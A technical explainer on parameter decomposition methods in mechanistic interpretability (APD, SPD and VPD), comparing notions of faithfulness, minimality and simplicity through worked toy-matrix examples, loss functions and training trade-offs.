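# Minimality versus faithfulness in attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition

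## Splitting a network's weights into components, and three meanings of faithfulness

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a neural network arrives at its outputs. These methods split a trained network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards, into components that add up to the original weights. The aim is that only a few components matter for any one input, so a researcher could study how the network handled a particular sentence by looking at only those few.

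Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and Lee Sharkey have worked on three methods of this kind. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025), written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) introduced SPD, which needs less memory and tuning than APD. Both papers decompose only toy networks, small enough for the researchers to have a good idea of the right answer beforehand. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, May 2026) introduced adVersarial parameter decomposition (VPD) and applied it to a language model with 67 million parameters.

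In all three methods, using fewer components per input tends to make the components a worse copy of the network, and the copy can be worse in more than one way.

### Weights, components and ablation

A layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, $x$, multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. One common choice, the ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The intermediate results are the network's activations, which vary with the input while the weights stay fixed.

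The target model is the trained network under study. Its parameter vector $\theta^*$ lists the entries of all its weight matrices in one long row. A parameter component $P_c$ is another vector of the same length, though most of its entries may be zero. The vector $\theta^*$ implements everything the network does, while the zero vector implements nothing. In the APD paper, Braun and colleagues look for the network's mechanisms between these two extremes.

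A rank-one matrix is a column times a row, $uv^\top$. Multiplying it by $x$ gives $u(v^\top x)$, where $v^\top x$ is a single number measuring how much of $x$ lies along the direction $v$, so the output is always a multiple of $u$. The rank of any other matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. APD's components are whole parameter vectors, each of which takes about as much memory to store as the target model. SPD and VPD instead use rank-one pieces of individual weight matrices, called subcomponents, and a later step groups the ones that belong together into full parameter components.

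Ablating a component means scaling it down, partly or all the way to zero, and running the network again. If the output stays the same, the component was unnecessary on that input. This can easily happen, either because $x$ is orthogonal to $v$, so the component $uv^\top$ contributes zero, or because a later ReLU removes its contribution.

The more popular approach, sparse dictionary learning, decomposes activations rather than weights. It looks for a large set of directions such that each activation vector combines only a few of them. But activations are the results of a computation, so this doesn't explain how the weights turn one layer's directions into the next layer's, and nothing in the method makes those connections sparse. The method also doesn't determine how many directions there should be. Larger dictionaries give finer and more specialised directions, a problem called feature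 splitting, so the description of even a layer that applies a plain linear map can keep getting longer. Decomposing weights may be better constrained, because the components must add up to a given set of weights.

### The three criteria and the reason for them

Braun and colleagues set out three desirable properties in the APD paper, and the later methods keep them:

- Faithfulness: the components sum to the target model's parameters.
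- Minimality: as few components as possible suffice to reproduce the network's behaviour on any one input.
- Simplicity: each component involves as little computational machinery as possible, which for APD and SPD means few ranks and few layers.

The motive is the minimum description length principle, on which the best account of some data is the shortest. Suppose a decomposition has $C$ components, and someone wants to write down which of them the network used on input $x$, and how strongly. Naming one component out of $C$ takes $\log_2 C$ bits. Recording its effect takes another $\alpha$ bits for each rank it has, where $\alpha$ is a precision that the researcher picks. The bill for one input is then

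$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MDL}}(x)=\sum_{c\ \text{active on}\ x}\Big(\log_2 C+\alpha\sum_l \mathrm{rank}(P_{c,l})\Big)$$

where $P_{c,l}$ is the part of component $c$ that sits in weight matrix $l$. The $\log_2 C$ term counts components and so rewards minimality; the $\alpha$ term counts ranks and so rewards simplicity.

The formula also determines when two pieces should count as one component. Two rank-one pieces that always act together take $2\log_2 C+2\alpha$ bits to describe as separate components and $\log_2 C+2\alpha$ bits as a merged one. With 1,024 components, merging them saves ten bits on every input where they act. If they often act separately, merging adds $\alpha$ unnecessary bits each time only one of them has any effect. With a very large $\alpha$, the shortest description therefore splits everything into rank-one components. At $\alpha=0$, extra ranks add no bits, so the shortest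 description merges everything into a single component, which is the target model itself.

This formula doesn't include the target model's weights, so faithfulness must be added as a separate term. An interpreter also wants a short description of the computation, while the formula measures the description length of the parameters in use, which Braun and colleagues concede in the VPD report is only a proxy.

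### Any two criteria are easy to meet

Consider a network that consists of one weight matrix and doubles each of its two inputs, and suppose that only one of the inputs is ever non-zero at a time:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{A}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}}_{B}$$

$A$ and $B$ are the sensible decomposition. They sum to $W$, both have rank one, and each input involves just one of them. If we drop any one of these criteria, nonsensical decompositions can satisfy the other two.

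If components didn't have to be simple, $W$ itself could be the only component. This decomposition would sum to $W$ exactly and use one component per input, but we would learn nothing from it.

Without minimality, almost any way of cutting $W$ up will do, for instance

$$W=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{P}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{Q}$$

$P$ and $Q$ each have rank one and sum exactly to $W$. On the input $(1,0)$, $P$ gives $(1,1)$ and $Q$ gives $(1,-1)$, so both are needed to produce the correct output, $(2,0)$. Both are also needed on $(0,1)$. Splitting $P$ and $Q$ into fifty equal parts each gives a hundred components, which still sum to $W$ and are all necessary on every input.

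Without faithfulness, the components need have little to do with the network:

$$J_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&3\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\3&2\end{pmatrix}$$

$J_1$ turns $(1,0)$ into $(2,0)$, and $J_2$ turns $(0,1)$ into $(0,2)$. That is one rank-one component per input and a perfect output each time. The threes are arbitrary, and the two matrices do not add up to $W$. (Simplicity on its own is easier still: a set of all-zero matrices has no machinery in it at all.)

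### Three meanings of faithfulness

Unfortunately it is possible to repair the sum. Add a leftover component,

$$R=W-J_1-J_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&-3\\-3&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and $J_1$, $J_2$ and $R$ sum to $W$ exactly, while each input still gets its correct output from a single rank-one component. $R$ is never active, so its rank of two adds nothing to the description length. By the letter of the criteria this decomposition does as well as $A$ and $B$, and it is still junk. In an appendix to the APD paper Braun and colleagues describe the general trick: take a set of expert networks, one for each task, that have nothing to do with the target model's internals, and let the last component be whatever is missing from the sum.

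So "faithful" can mean several things, and they need separate names.

*Parameter faithfulness* is how closely the components sum to the original weights. The APD and SPD papers call this simply "faithfulness". If the sum is exact, the network with every component switched on is the original network, so it behaves correctly. But correct behavior doesn't imply an exact sum. Halving the weights and bias going into a ReLU neuron and doubling the weights coming out changes the parameters but not the network's behavior.

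*Output reconstruction* is how closely the network reproduces the target model's output after someone removes or scales down the components that seem unimportant for the input at hand. In the all-or-nothing case, let $s_c(x)$ be 1 for each component that stays and 0 for each that goes. Output reconstruction is good when

$$f\Big(x\,\Big|\,\sum_c s_c(x)P_c\Big)\approx f(x\,|\,\theta^*)$$

where $f(x\,|\,\theta)$ is the output of a network with parameters $\theta$. This tests one setting of the weights per input.

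*Mechanistic faithfulness* is the stricter demand that the output survive the removal of unimportant components in any combination and by any amount. In place of $s_c(x)$, each component gets a multiplier, called a mask, that may lie anywhere between $s_c(x)$ and 1, and the output has to stay approximately the same for every permitted choice of masks. The junk decomposition fails at once. On the input $(1,0)$, where the correct output is $(2,0)$ and only $J_1$ is supposed to matter:

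| Components switched on | Output |
|---|---|
| $J_1$, $J_2$ and $R$ | $(2,\,0)$ |
| $J_1$ alone | $(2,\,0)$ |
| $J_1$ and $J_2$ | $(2,\,3)$ |
| $J_1$ and $R$ | $(2,\,-3)$ |
| $J_1$, $R$ and half of $J_2$ | $(2,\,-1.5)$ |

$J_2$ and $R$ cancel each other out, so they can be removed together without harm, but not separately. In the VPD report, Braun and colleagues count such components as important. By that standard, the junk decomposition needs all three components on every input, so minimality counts against it after all. $A$ and $B$ avoid this problem because $B$ contributes zero on $(1,0)$ whatever its mask.

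The main argument for such a strict demand is that explanations of single inputs should combine. If one set of components accounts for the network's behaviour on $x_1$ and another accounts for its behaviour on $x_2$, switching on both sets should give the right output on either input. Otherwise the two explanations cannot be parts of one larger explanation. $A$ and $B$ pass this test, but $J_1$ and $J_2$ fail it, because together they give $(2,3)$ on an input where $J_1$ alone was correct. At the extreme, as Braun and colleagues point out, one could invent a separate component for every training item, each tuned to produce the right output on that item. Output reconstruction would be perfect, but the result would be a giant lookup table that someone could build without looking inside the target model. Good output reconstruction is therefore necessary for mechanistic faithfulness but far from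 sufficient.

This also bears on the claim that parameter decomposition avoids feature splitting. In the APD paper, Braun and colleagues attributed this to the requirement that the components sum to the network's weights, since extra components would stop the total from matching. That argument seems too hasty, because a leftover component can easily correct the total. The VPD report instead emphasizes that components can be ablated in any combination, which is the more convincing reason.

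Nobody can check mechanistic faithfulness in full. If only one of a hundred components matters, there are $2^{99}$ ways of switching the others on and off, about $6\times10^{29}$, before counting partial ablations. The methods therefore approximate the check: APD estimates the effect of ablation from gradients, SPD tries random masks, and VPD also searches for the most damaging masks.

### Superposition

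The two-by-two matrix above had two sensible components, but a matrix inside a trained network may have more components than rows or columns. This is because of superposition, in which a network represents more features (roughly, properties of the input) than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles.

The usual illustration is a toy model that Elhage and colleagues published in 2022 and that both the APD and SPD papers use as a test case. It compresses five input features into two dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them as $\hat{x}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b)$, where $W$ has two rows and five columns. After training on inputs with few active features, the five columns often point to the corners of a regular pentagon. If only feature 3 is active, $Wx$ is a multiple of column 3, because the other four columns are multiplied by zero. $W^\top$ then takes the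 dot product of this vector with each of the five columns, and because the columns are not at right angles, some of the signal leaks into the wrong outputs. If the columns have length one, each neighbour on the pentagon receives $\cos 72^\circ$, or about 0.31, of the signal. The ReLU removes the leaks if they fall below a threshold set by the bias $b$.

The natural components here are the five columns, each padded with zeros to the full size of the matrix:

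$$Z^{(c)}=W_{:,c}\,e_c^\top$$

where $W_{:,c}$ is column $c$ and $e_c$ is a list with a 1 in place $c$ and zeros elsewhere. Each $Z^{(c)}$ has rank one, the five sum to $W$, and an input with one active feature requires only one of them. That makes five components for a matrix of rank two. Singular value decomposition, the textbook way of writing a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, stops at two pieces and so could not find these five even in principle. SPD and VPD accordingly allow more subcomponents per matrix than the matrix has rows or columns.

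### Where the criteria pull apart

With one input active at a time, $A$ and $B$ satisfied every criterion with no trade-off. Suppose the second input of the doubling network is also faintly active, as in $(1,\,0.1)$, so the correct output is $(2,\,0.2)$. Keeping both $A$ and $B$ gives the correct output with two components. Keeping only $A$ gives $(2,0)$, which uses one fewer component but introduces an error of 0.2 in the output.

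There is a sneakier way to save it. If the second input usually runs at a tenth of the first, one can change $A$ to

$$A'=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0.2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

which produces $(2,\,0.2)$ by itself. The count is back to one and the output is right, but $A'$ and $B$ now add up to a matrix with 0.2 where $W$ has zero. The error has moved out of the output and into the weights.

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to the SPD paper that "these properties can trade off against each other". They give each property a numerical weight and minimise the weighted total. The criteria do not determine these weights, so whoever runs the method has to choose them.

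## Attribution-based decomposition: a fixed number of active components

In APD, the researcher chooses before training how many components may be active per input on average. Training then adjusts the components so that this number of them, $k$, reproduces the network's output as well as possible.

Training starts from $C$ random parameter vectors. Each step takes a batch of inputs and has five stages:

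1. Run the target model on each input and compute the gradient of every output with respect to every weight.
2. Use the gradients to estimate how much each component matters on each input. This estimate is the component's attribution.
3. Keep the components with the highest attributions and switch off the rest.
4. Run the network again with only the kept components. This run is the sparse pass.
5. Compute three losses and adjust the components to lower their weighted sum.

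(APD doesn't split up the biases. They form one extra component that is always on.)

### Estimating importance from gradients

Gradients are a much cheaper guide to importance than running the network with every combination of ablations. The gradient $\partial f_o/\partial\theta_i$ is the rate at which output $o$ changes as weight $i$ changes. Multiplying it by the component's own entry for that weight, and adding up over all weights, estimates how much output $o$ would change if the component disappeared. The attribution is the root mean square of these estimates over the $d$ outputs:

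$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_i \frac{\partial f_o(x\,|\,\theta^*)}{\partial\theta_i}\,P_{c,i}\Big)^2}$$

For a single weight matrix with no nonlinearity, the estimate is exact, because the inner sum is entry $o$ of $P_c x$. In the doubling network from the previous section, with the input $(1,\,0.1)$, $A$ contributes $(2,0)$ and $B$ contributes $(0,\,0.2)$. Their attributions are about 1.41 and 0.14, so APD with $k=1$ keeps $A$.

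With $k=1$, selecting components by the same formula would give the junk decomposition a large error, which training would then have to correct. On the input $(1,0)$, $J_1$ has an attribution of 1.41, while $J_2$ and the leftover $R$ have 2.12 each. The formula scores each component separately, so the cancellation between $J_2$ and $R$ doesn't lower their scores. APD would therefore keep $J_2$ or $R$ instead of $J_1$, and the sparse pass would output $(0,3)$ or $(0,-3)$ instead of $(2,0)$.

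The estimate extends a straight line from the current weights, but in deeper networks the true effect of an ablation may follow a curve. For example, attention layers use a softmax to turn scores into proportions that sum to one. Suppose there are two scores, one higher by 10, and a single component produces the whole difference. The softmax gives the higher score a proportion of 0.99995. Removing the component would reduce this to 0.5, but the curve is so flat there that the gradient predicts a decrease of only about 0.0005. The attribution is about a thousand times too small, so top-k could easily leave out a component that the network depends on.

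Braun and colleagues expect gradient attributions to fail in some cases, for example when a softmax is saturated. None of their toy models contains a softmax, so this problem could not arise in their experiments. The models do contain ReLUs, which can cause a similar problem. If one component adds 2 to a neuron's input and another subtracts 3, the neuron's output and gradient are both zero, so neither component gets any attribution through it. Yet removing the second component would raise the output to 2.

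Even this shortcut takes a lot of compute, because it needs one backward pass (the computation that produces gradients) for every output of the network. A toy model with 100 outputs needs 100 passes per step, and a language model typically has tens of thousands of outputs, one for each token in its vocabulary. Braun and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a randomised technique might reduce this to one pass.

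### The three losses

The sparse pass uses the weights $\kappa(x)=\sum_c s_c(x)P_c$, where $s_c(x)$ is again 1 for the components that stay on and 0 for the others. The losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}}=\sum_i\Big(\theta^*_i-\sum_c P_{c,i}\Big)^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}}(x)=D\big(f(x\,|\,\theta^*),\,f(x\,|\,\kappa(x))\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}}(x)=\sum_c s_c(x)\sum_{l,m}|\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

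$D$ is a measure of distance between outputs, such as the mean squared error. The $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ are the singular values of component $c$ in weight matrix $l$, meaning the sizes of the rank-one pieces into which singular value decomposition splits that matrix. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}}$$

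where the researcher picks $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $p$.

The minimality loss has a misleading name, because it measures output reconstruction and doesn't fall when fewer components are active. Only $k$ limits how many are active. If $k$ were equal to $C$, the sparse pass would use every component, and any set of components that summed to the target model's parameters would have a minimality loss of zero.

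Braun and colleagues derive these losses from the description length in the previous section, which depends on the number of active components and their ranks. Sparsity can make the description much shorter. With 1,024 components and 10 bits of precision, recording the effect of every component on an input takes 10,240 bits, while naming three active rank-one components and recording their effects takes 60. But the number of active components and their ranks are whole numbers. When the weights change slightly, they either stay constant or jump, so gradient descent can't reduce them directly and APD needs substitutes.

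The penalty on singular values (a Schatten norm) substitutes for the rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values, and $|\lambda|^p$ approaches 1 for every non-zero $\lambda$ as $p$ approaches 0. In the experiments, however, Braun and colleagues set $p$ to 0.9 or 1, where the penalty depends more on the size of the singular values than on how many there are. The derivation also counts $\alpha$ bits for every rank in a component, as if each rank had its own recorded number, although $A_c(x)$ is one number per component whatever its rank.

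Top-k is the substitute for the number of components. If a sparse pass with a small $k$ reproduces the output, then few components were necessary. But top-k changes the trade-off, because it fixes the same total for every batch, whereas in the description length each active component adds to a total that varies with how many components the inputs require. Braun and colleagues also tried replacing top-k with a penalty, adding $\sum_c |A_c(x)|^p$ to the loss. In their early trials it worked less well, and they don't know why.

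In some experiments, a fourth term compares hidden activations in the sparse pass with those in the target model. Without it, components might reach the right output by a different computation, because the attributions are imperfect. The term can also make training easier in deeper networks by letting APD match the target model layer by layer. However, theories of computation in superposition predict that unused mechanisms add a little noise to the inputs of later neurons, which the nonlinearity then removes. A decomposition that switches unused mechanisms off shouldn't have to reproduce this noise. Braun and colleagues compared activations after the ReLU, where most of the noise should be gone, but they consider the right balance an open problem.

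### What happens when $k$ is wrong

If four inputs in a batch need 1, 1, 2 and 3 mechanisms, the batch needs seven active components in total, so the right $k$ is $7/4=1.75$ per input. Ordinary top-k would give every input the same number. With two each, the first two inputs would have one too many and the last would have one too few. APD instead uses batch top-k, which pools the attributions of the whole batch and keeps the seven highest, whichever inputs they belong to.

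Suppose the researcher allows only five active components. Two necessary components must then stay off, so the output is wrong on at least one input. Training can correct this error only by changing the components that are on. If the third input needs mechanisms 1 and 2 but only component 1 is on, copying mechanism 2's weights into component 1 fixes the output. Component 1 then implements both mechanisms, and its higher rank raises the simplicity loss, even on inputs that need only mechanism 1.

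With ten there are three places to spare, and top-k fills them anyway. A mechanism can now sit half in one component and half in another. The sum is right, and so is the output as long as both halves are on. The only objection comes from the simplicity loss, and it is a weak one. Splitting a singular value $\lambda$ in half changes its penalty from $\lambda^p$ to

$$2\,(\lambda/2)^p=2^{1-p}\,\lambda^p$$

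which is 7% more at $p=0.9$ and no more at all at $p=1$. The components start out as random mixtures, so it isn't surprising that some mechanisms stay spread out.

Seven is only right for this batch, and another four inputs might need four components or twelve. Braun and colleagues discuss this problem for a toy network with 100 input features, each active 1% of the time, so that on average one feature is active per input. The natural choice is $k=1$, but then roughly half of all batches have more active features than components. They chose 1.28, so that almost no batch ran short. With the batch size of 256 that they give in this discussion, the average batch has 256 active features with a standard deviation of about 16, while $k=1.28$ allows 327 components. That is about 4.5 standard deviations of safety, at the price of some 70 surplus components in a typical batch. (Their list of training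 settings has batches of 2,048 instead. At that size $k=1.1$ would have been equally safe, so larger batches are one way to reduce the surplus.)

On inputs with one active feature, the decomposed network was accurate for every feature at $k=1.28$. When Braun and colleagues activated only the most attributed component, the error became large for a sizeable minority of features. These tended to be the features for which APD normally activated several components. Training with $k=1$ reduced the number of such features, but more components then fully represented two features each. A two-layer version of the network showed the same pattern.

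The values of $k$ that worked don't follow an obvious rule either:

| Target model | Active features per input (average) | $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition, 5 features | 0.25 | 0.211 |
| Superposition, 40 features | 2 | 1 |
| 100 features, 50 neurons | 1 | 1.28 |
| Hand-built network, 4 functions | 0.2 | 0.2217 |

In the 40-feature model, $k$ is only half the number of active features, perhaps because many of them are so faint that leaving them out does little harm. The researchers generated the data in all four cases, so they knew the average. Bushnaq and colleagues object that nobody would know it for a realistic network. They also consider APD's division of one output matrix into about 100 components a mistake, and blame it on a badly chosen $k$.

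### Which components get trained

The number $k$ limits how many components are active on one input, but not how many are used across the whole dataset. The podcast host Filan (2025), in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, raised this as an objection to Sharkey. Suppose two inputs rely on the same three mechanisms. APD might use components 1, 3 and 5 for one input and components 2, 4 and 6 for the other, and both choices would stay within the top-k limit.

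Sharkey answered that training tends to concentrate each mechanism in one component. If two components respond to the same feature, one usually has a slightly higher attribution. When there is room for only one, that component stays on and training strengthens its role, making it more likely to stay on next time. Perhaps a simpler answer is that two full-strength copies of a mechanism would add up to twice the right weights, which the faithfulness loss penalises. Two half-strength copies have the right sum, but either one alone produces only half the effect, which the minimality loss penalises. Duplicates can therefore survive only when $k$ leaves room for both, as in the case of ten above.

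This concentration also has a drawback. The minimality loss depends only on the components in the sparse pass, so its gradients reach only those. A component that top-k keeps leaving out gets no input-specific training signal. The faithfulness loss still updates it, but that loss moves every component in the same direction, to close whatever gap remains between the sum of the components and the original network's weights. Many components end up "dead", meaning that no input in the training data activates them. Braun and colleagues allowed for this by starting with 130 components where they wanted 100, and with 200 in the two-layer network.

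Bushnaq and colleagues list the restricted gradients among APD's main defects. They add that top-k makes the loss discontinuous, because a tiny change in the weights can swap one component for another, and that this tends to make gradient-based training unstable.

### Why the components come out too small

APD's components have roughly the right direction but are too small, by around a tenth in the superposition models. The simplicity penalty is enough to explain this. Take a single singular value whose true size is $\lambda^*$, and suppose training minimises the squared error plus a penalty with $p=1$:

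$$(\lambda^*-\lambda)^2+\alpha\lambda$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives

$$-2(\lambda^*-\lambda)+\alpha=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=\lambda^*-\frac{\alpha}{2}$$

With $\lambda^*=1$ and $\alpha=0.2$, the best value is 0.9, where the total is $0.01+0.18=0.19$, compared with 0.20 at the true value. Near $\lambda^*$ the squared error is almost flat while the penalty still has its full slope, so a small reduction in $\lambda$ always lowers the total. For other values of $p$, any non-zero optimum satisfies $\lambda^*-\lambda=\tfrac{\alpha p}{2}\lambda^{p-1}$, so it is also below $\lambda^*$. Multiplying the squared error by a coefficient $a$ narrows the gap at $p=1$ to $\alpha/2a$ but does not eliminate it.

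Bushnaq and colleagues describe the simplicity and faithfulness losses as in tension because if any component shrinks, others have to make up the difference for the sum to match the target weights.

They can do so, however. In the five-feature superposition model, the components summed to the target weights even though each was about a tenth too small, so the missing tenth must have been in other components. When those components are off, they add nothing to the simplicity loss for that input. The error then moves into the sparse pass, whose effective weights are only nine tenths of the right size, and the derivation above applies again with the output error in place of the weight error. This fits the explanation that Braun and colleagues had suggested, a trade-off between the minimality and simplicity losses. The two papers seem to be describing the same shrinkage, and where the missing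 weight goes determines which loss suffers. (In the 100-feature network, Braun and colleagues attribute much of the shrinkage to surplus components, because a mechanism that is spread over two components leaves each of them too small.)

### Memory, tuning and the move to SPD

Most criticism of APD comes from its developers, who had already acknowledged many of its problems in the paper that introduced it.

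The APD and SPD papers agree that full-size components take a lot of memory. This is manageable for the 100-feature network, whose two matrices hold 100,000 weights, so 130 components take 13 million numbers. Ten thousand components for a language model with 67 million parameters would take 670 billion numbers. If the number of components grows in proportion to the number of parameters $N$, memory use grows as $N^2$. Braun and colleagues accepted this as the worst case, but expected less demanding versions to be possible and pointed out that training sparse dictionaries on every layer of a network is computationally demanding too. Bushnaq and colleagues consider full-size components wasteful if most mechanisms have low rank and occupy only a few layers. A rank-one piece of a 50-by-1,000 matrix takes 1,050 numbers instead of 50,000.

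Both papers also report that APD needs a lot of tuning, but they emphasise different settings. Bushnaq and colleagues call $k$ "hyper-sensitive". In the APD appendix, Braun and colleagues wrote that the loss coefficients mattered more than $k$, and that the learning rate schedule, the batch size and $p$ mattered little. Their weight on simplicity, relative to the faithfulness loss, ranged from 0.7 in one experiment to 50 in another. For the hand-built network, small changes in the settings produced very different decompositions, and they describe the result they show as cherry-picked.

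Braun and colleagues had some hope that scale would help, because they had less trouble with larger toy models than with the smallest ones. Bushnaq and colleagues later found that APD worked poorly on networks of more than two layers because of this same sensitivity, which counts against that hope.

Braun and colleagues treated gradient attributions as a reasonable first approximation that would need replacing in larger networks. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues are more critical, arguing that attribution errors also affect what the components learn. If an attribution is wrong, the wrong component is active during the sparse pass, and training then pushes it to perform another component's function. Errors that always go in the same direction would bias the whole decomposition.

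SPD drops top-k, gradient attributions, full-size components and the simplicity loss all at once, so comparing the two methods can't show which change matters most. Bushnaq and colleagues offer their list of causes only as a hypothesis. One result in the APD appendix suggests that component size matters a lot. Braun and colleagues kept top-k and gradient attributions but restricted each component to rank one in every matrix of the two-layer network. No component could then hold two features' mechanisms in full, so a low $k$ no longer led to merging. Even at $k=1.28$, the partial copies almost disappeared.

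## Stochastic decomposition: a penalty on each active component

In SPD, small extra networks predict how far each component must stay on for a given input, and the loss adds a penalty for every prediction above zero. The number of active components can therefore vary with how many each input needs, so the researcher doesn't have to guess the average beforehand.

The components also have rank one from the start. SPD writes each weight matrix $W^l$ as a sum of $C$ subcomponents,

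$$W^l\approx\sum_{c=1}^{C}U_c^l\,(V_c^l)^\top$$

where $V_c^l$ is the direction that a subcomponent reads from its input and $U_c^l$ is the direction that it writes to its output. The researcher picks $C$, which may be larger than the number of rows or columns. (A reader on a forum doubted that SPD could find more working subcomponents than the longer side of a matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues replied that it can, but the only example they had was a preliminary result from a tiny language model.)

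### One training step

Each step takes a batch of inputs and has five stages:

1. Run the target model and record its outputs, along with the activations that enter each weight matrix.
2. Predict the causal importance $g$ of each subcomponent on each input, a number from 0 to 1.
3. Draw a random mask between $g$ and 1 for each subcomponent.
4. Run the network with all the masks in place, and then once more for each weight matrix with only that matrix masked.
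5. Compute four losses, and adjust the subcomponents and the predicting networks to lower their weighted sum.

In stage 2, each subcomponent has its own predicting network. The network takes one number as input, the dot product of $V_c^l$ with the activations entering the matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues call this number the inner activation. The network usually has one hidden layer of 16 neurons, with 49 trainable parameters in total, and its output is clamped between 0 and 1.

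The mask is

$$m=g+(1-g)\,r$$

where $r$ is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If $g=1$, the mask is always 1. If $g=0$, it can be anything from 0 to 1. Because $m$ is a smooth function of $g$ for any given $r$, the output error has a gradient with respect to $g$, and training can use it to correct the predictions.

A subcomponent's causal importance therefore indicates how much of it can be ablated without changing the output. An importance of 0 means that it can be scaled down by any amount, and an importance of 0.95 means that it can be scaled down by up to 5%. Mechanistic faithfulness requires that the output also stay the same when subcomponents are scaled down together within these limits.

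Under this definition, a subcomponent can count as important even if removing it alone would not change the output. Suppose the output is right as long as either of two subcomponents is fully on. Importances of 1 and 0 then satisfy the definition, and so do 0 and 1. Whichever subcomponent has the 1 counts as important, although the other could replace it. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, since networks sometimes compensate for damage to one of their parts.

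### The four losses

The faithfulness loss is APD's, except that it is now an average over the $N$ weights of the target model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}}=\frac1N\sum_l\sum_{i,j}\Big(W^l_{ij}-\sum_c U^l_{i,c}V^l_{j,c}\Big)^2$$

The stochastic reconstruction loss compares the output of the masked network with that of the target model. If $W'^l(r)$ is matrix $l$ with its subcomponents multiplied by their masks, and $D$ is again a distance between outputs, then for one random draw

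$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}}=D\big(f(x\,|\,W'^1(r),\dots,W'^L(r)),\;f(x\,|\,W^1,\dots,W^L)\big)$$

In principle the loss averages over several draws per step, but Bushnaq and colleagues found one to be enough.

The layerwise version masks one matrix at a time and averages over the $L$ matrices:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}}=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}D\big(f(x\,|\,W^1,\dots,W'^l(r),\dots,W^L),\;f(x\,|\,W^1,\dots,W^L)\big)$$

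The importance minimality loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}}=\sum_l\sum_c|g_c^l(x)|^p$$

and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}}+\beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}}+\beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}}+\beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}}$$

Despite its name, APD's minimality loss measured output reconstruction. SPD's importance loss falls when fewer subcomponents are active. Without it, the networks that predict importances could set them all to 1, and the reconstruction losses would then be zero for any subcomponents that summed to the original model's weights.

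SPD has no simplicity loss because each subcomponent already has rank one, the minimum. The importance loss partly replaces it by penalising mechanisms of higher rank. A mechanism of rank 50 needs fifty subcomponents, so its penalty is fifty times that of a rank-one mechanism on every input that uses it. This corresponds to the $\alpha$ term in the description-length formula from the first section, which counts ranks. The loss has no equivalent of the $\log_2 C$ term, which rewards treating pieces that act together as a single component. That term only applies when the researcher groups the subcomponents afterwards. A mechanism spread over two layers likewise has twice the penalty of one that fits in a single matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that SPD, like APD, favours mechanisms confined to one layer, and they would like a loss that does so less.

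The layerwise loss masks one matrix at a time. This is a special case of masking all of them, with $r=1$ everywhere else, so adding the loss shouldn't move the best solution much. Bushnaq and colleagues added it because randomly scaling every subcomponent in a run gives a noisy training signal. In the VPD report, Braun and colleagues say it also makes the tested ablations more varied. This seems right. If the other matrices contain a hundred unimportant subcomponents, the chance that all their random masks exceed 0.9 is $10^{-100}$, so the all-matrix loss practically never tests a network with one damaged matrix and the rest intact.

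The drawback of the layerwise loss is that it needs a separate run for each matrix, or 24 runs per step for the language model in the VPD report. VPD merges the two losses by masking a randomly chosen subset of the matrices in a single run. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, had used random subsets of layers for a different reason. They decomposed OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 small on only two sentences, and most of the network had no role in either. Training could therefore create new computations in the unused subcomponents instead of finding the network's existing ones. Varying which layers are masked makes this harder, because some parts of a new circuit may be missing on any given run.

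### Why the masks are random

Setting each mask equal to $g$ would be simpler, but it would let the importances do part of the computation. Consider a network that doubles its input with a single weight, 2. A subcomponent of size 4 with an importance of 0.5 would give the right output, because its mask would be exactly 0.5. Adding a second subcomponent of size −2 with an importance of 0 would make the subcomponents sum to the original weight without changing the output. With $p=1$, this pair has an importance penalty of 0.5, while the intended solution, one subcomponent of size 2 with an importance of 1, has a penalty of 1.

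Random masks stop this from working. On an input of 1, the output is now $4m_1-2m_2$, where $m_1$ lies between 0.5 and 1 and $m_2$ between 0 and 1, so it can be anything from 0 to 4. The average squared error is 0.67. If $\beta_3=0.003$, the lower importance penalty reduces the loss by only 0.0015.

The junk decomposition from the first section also fails, because $J_2$ and $R$ cancel only when their masks are equal. If both have an importance of 0, the squared error on the input $(1,0)$ averages 1.5. Giving both an importance of 1 removes the error but raises the importance penalty.

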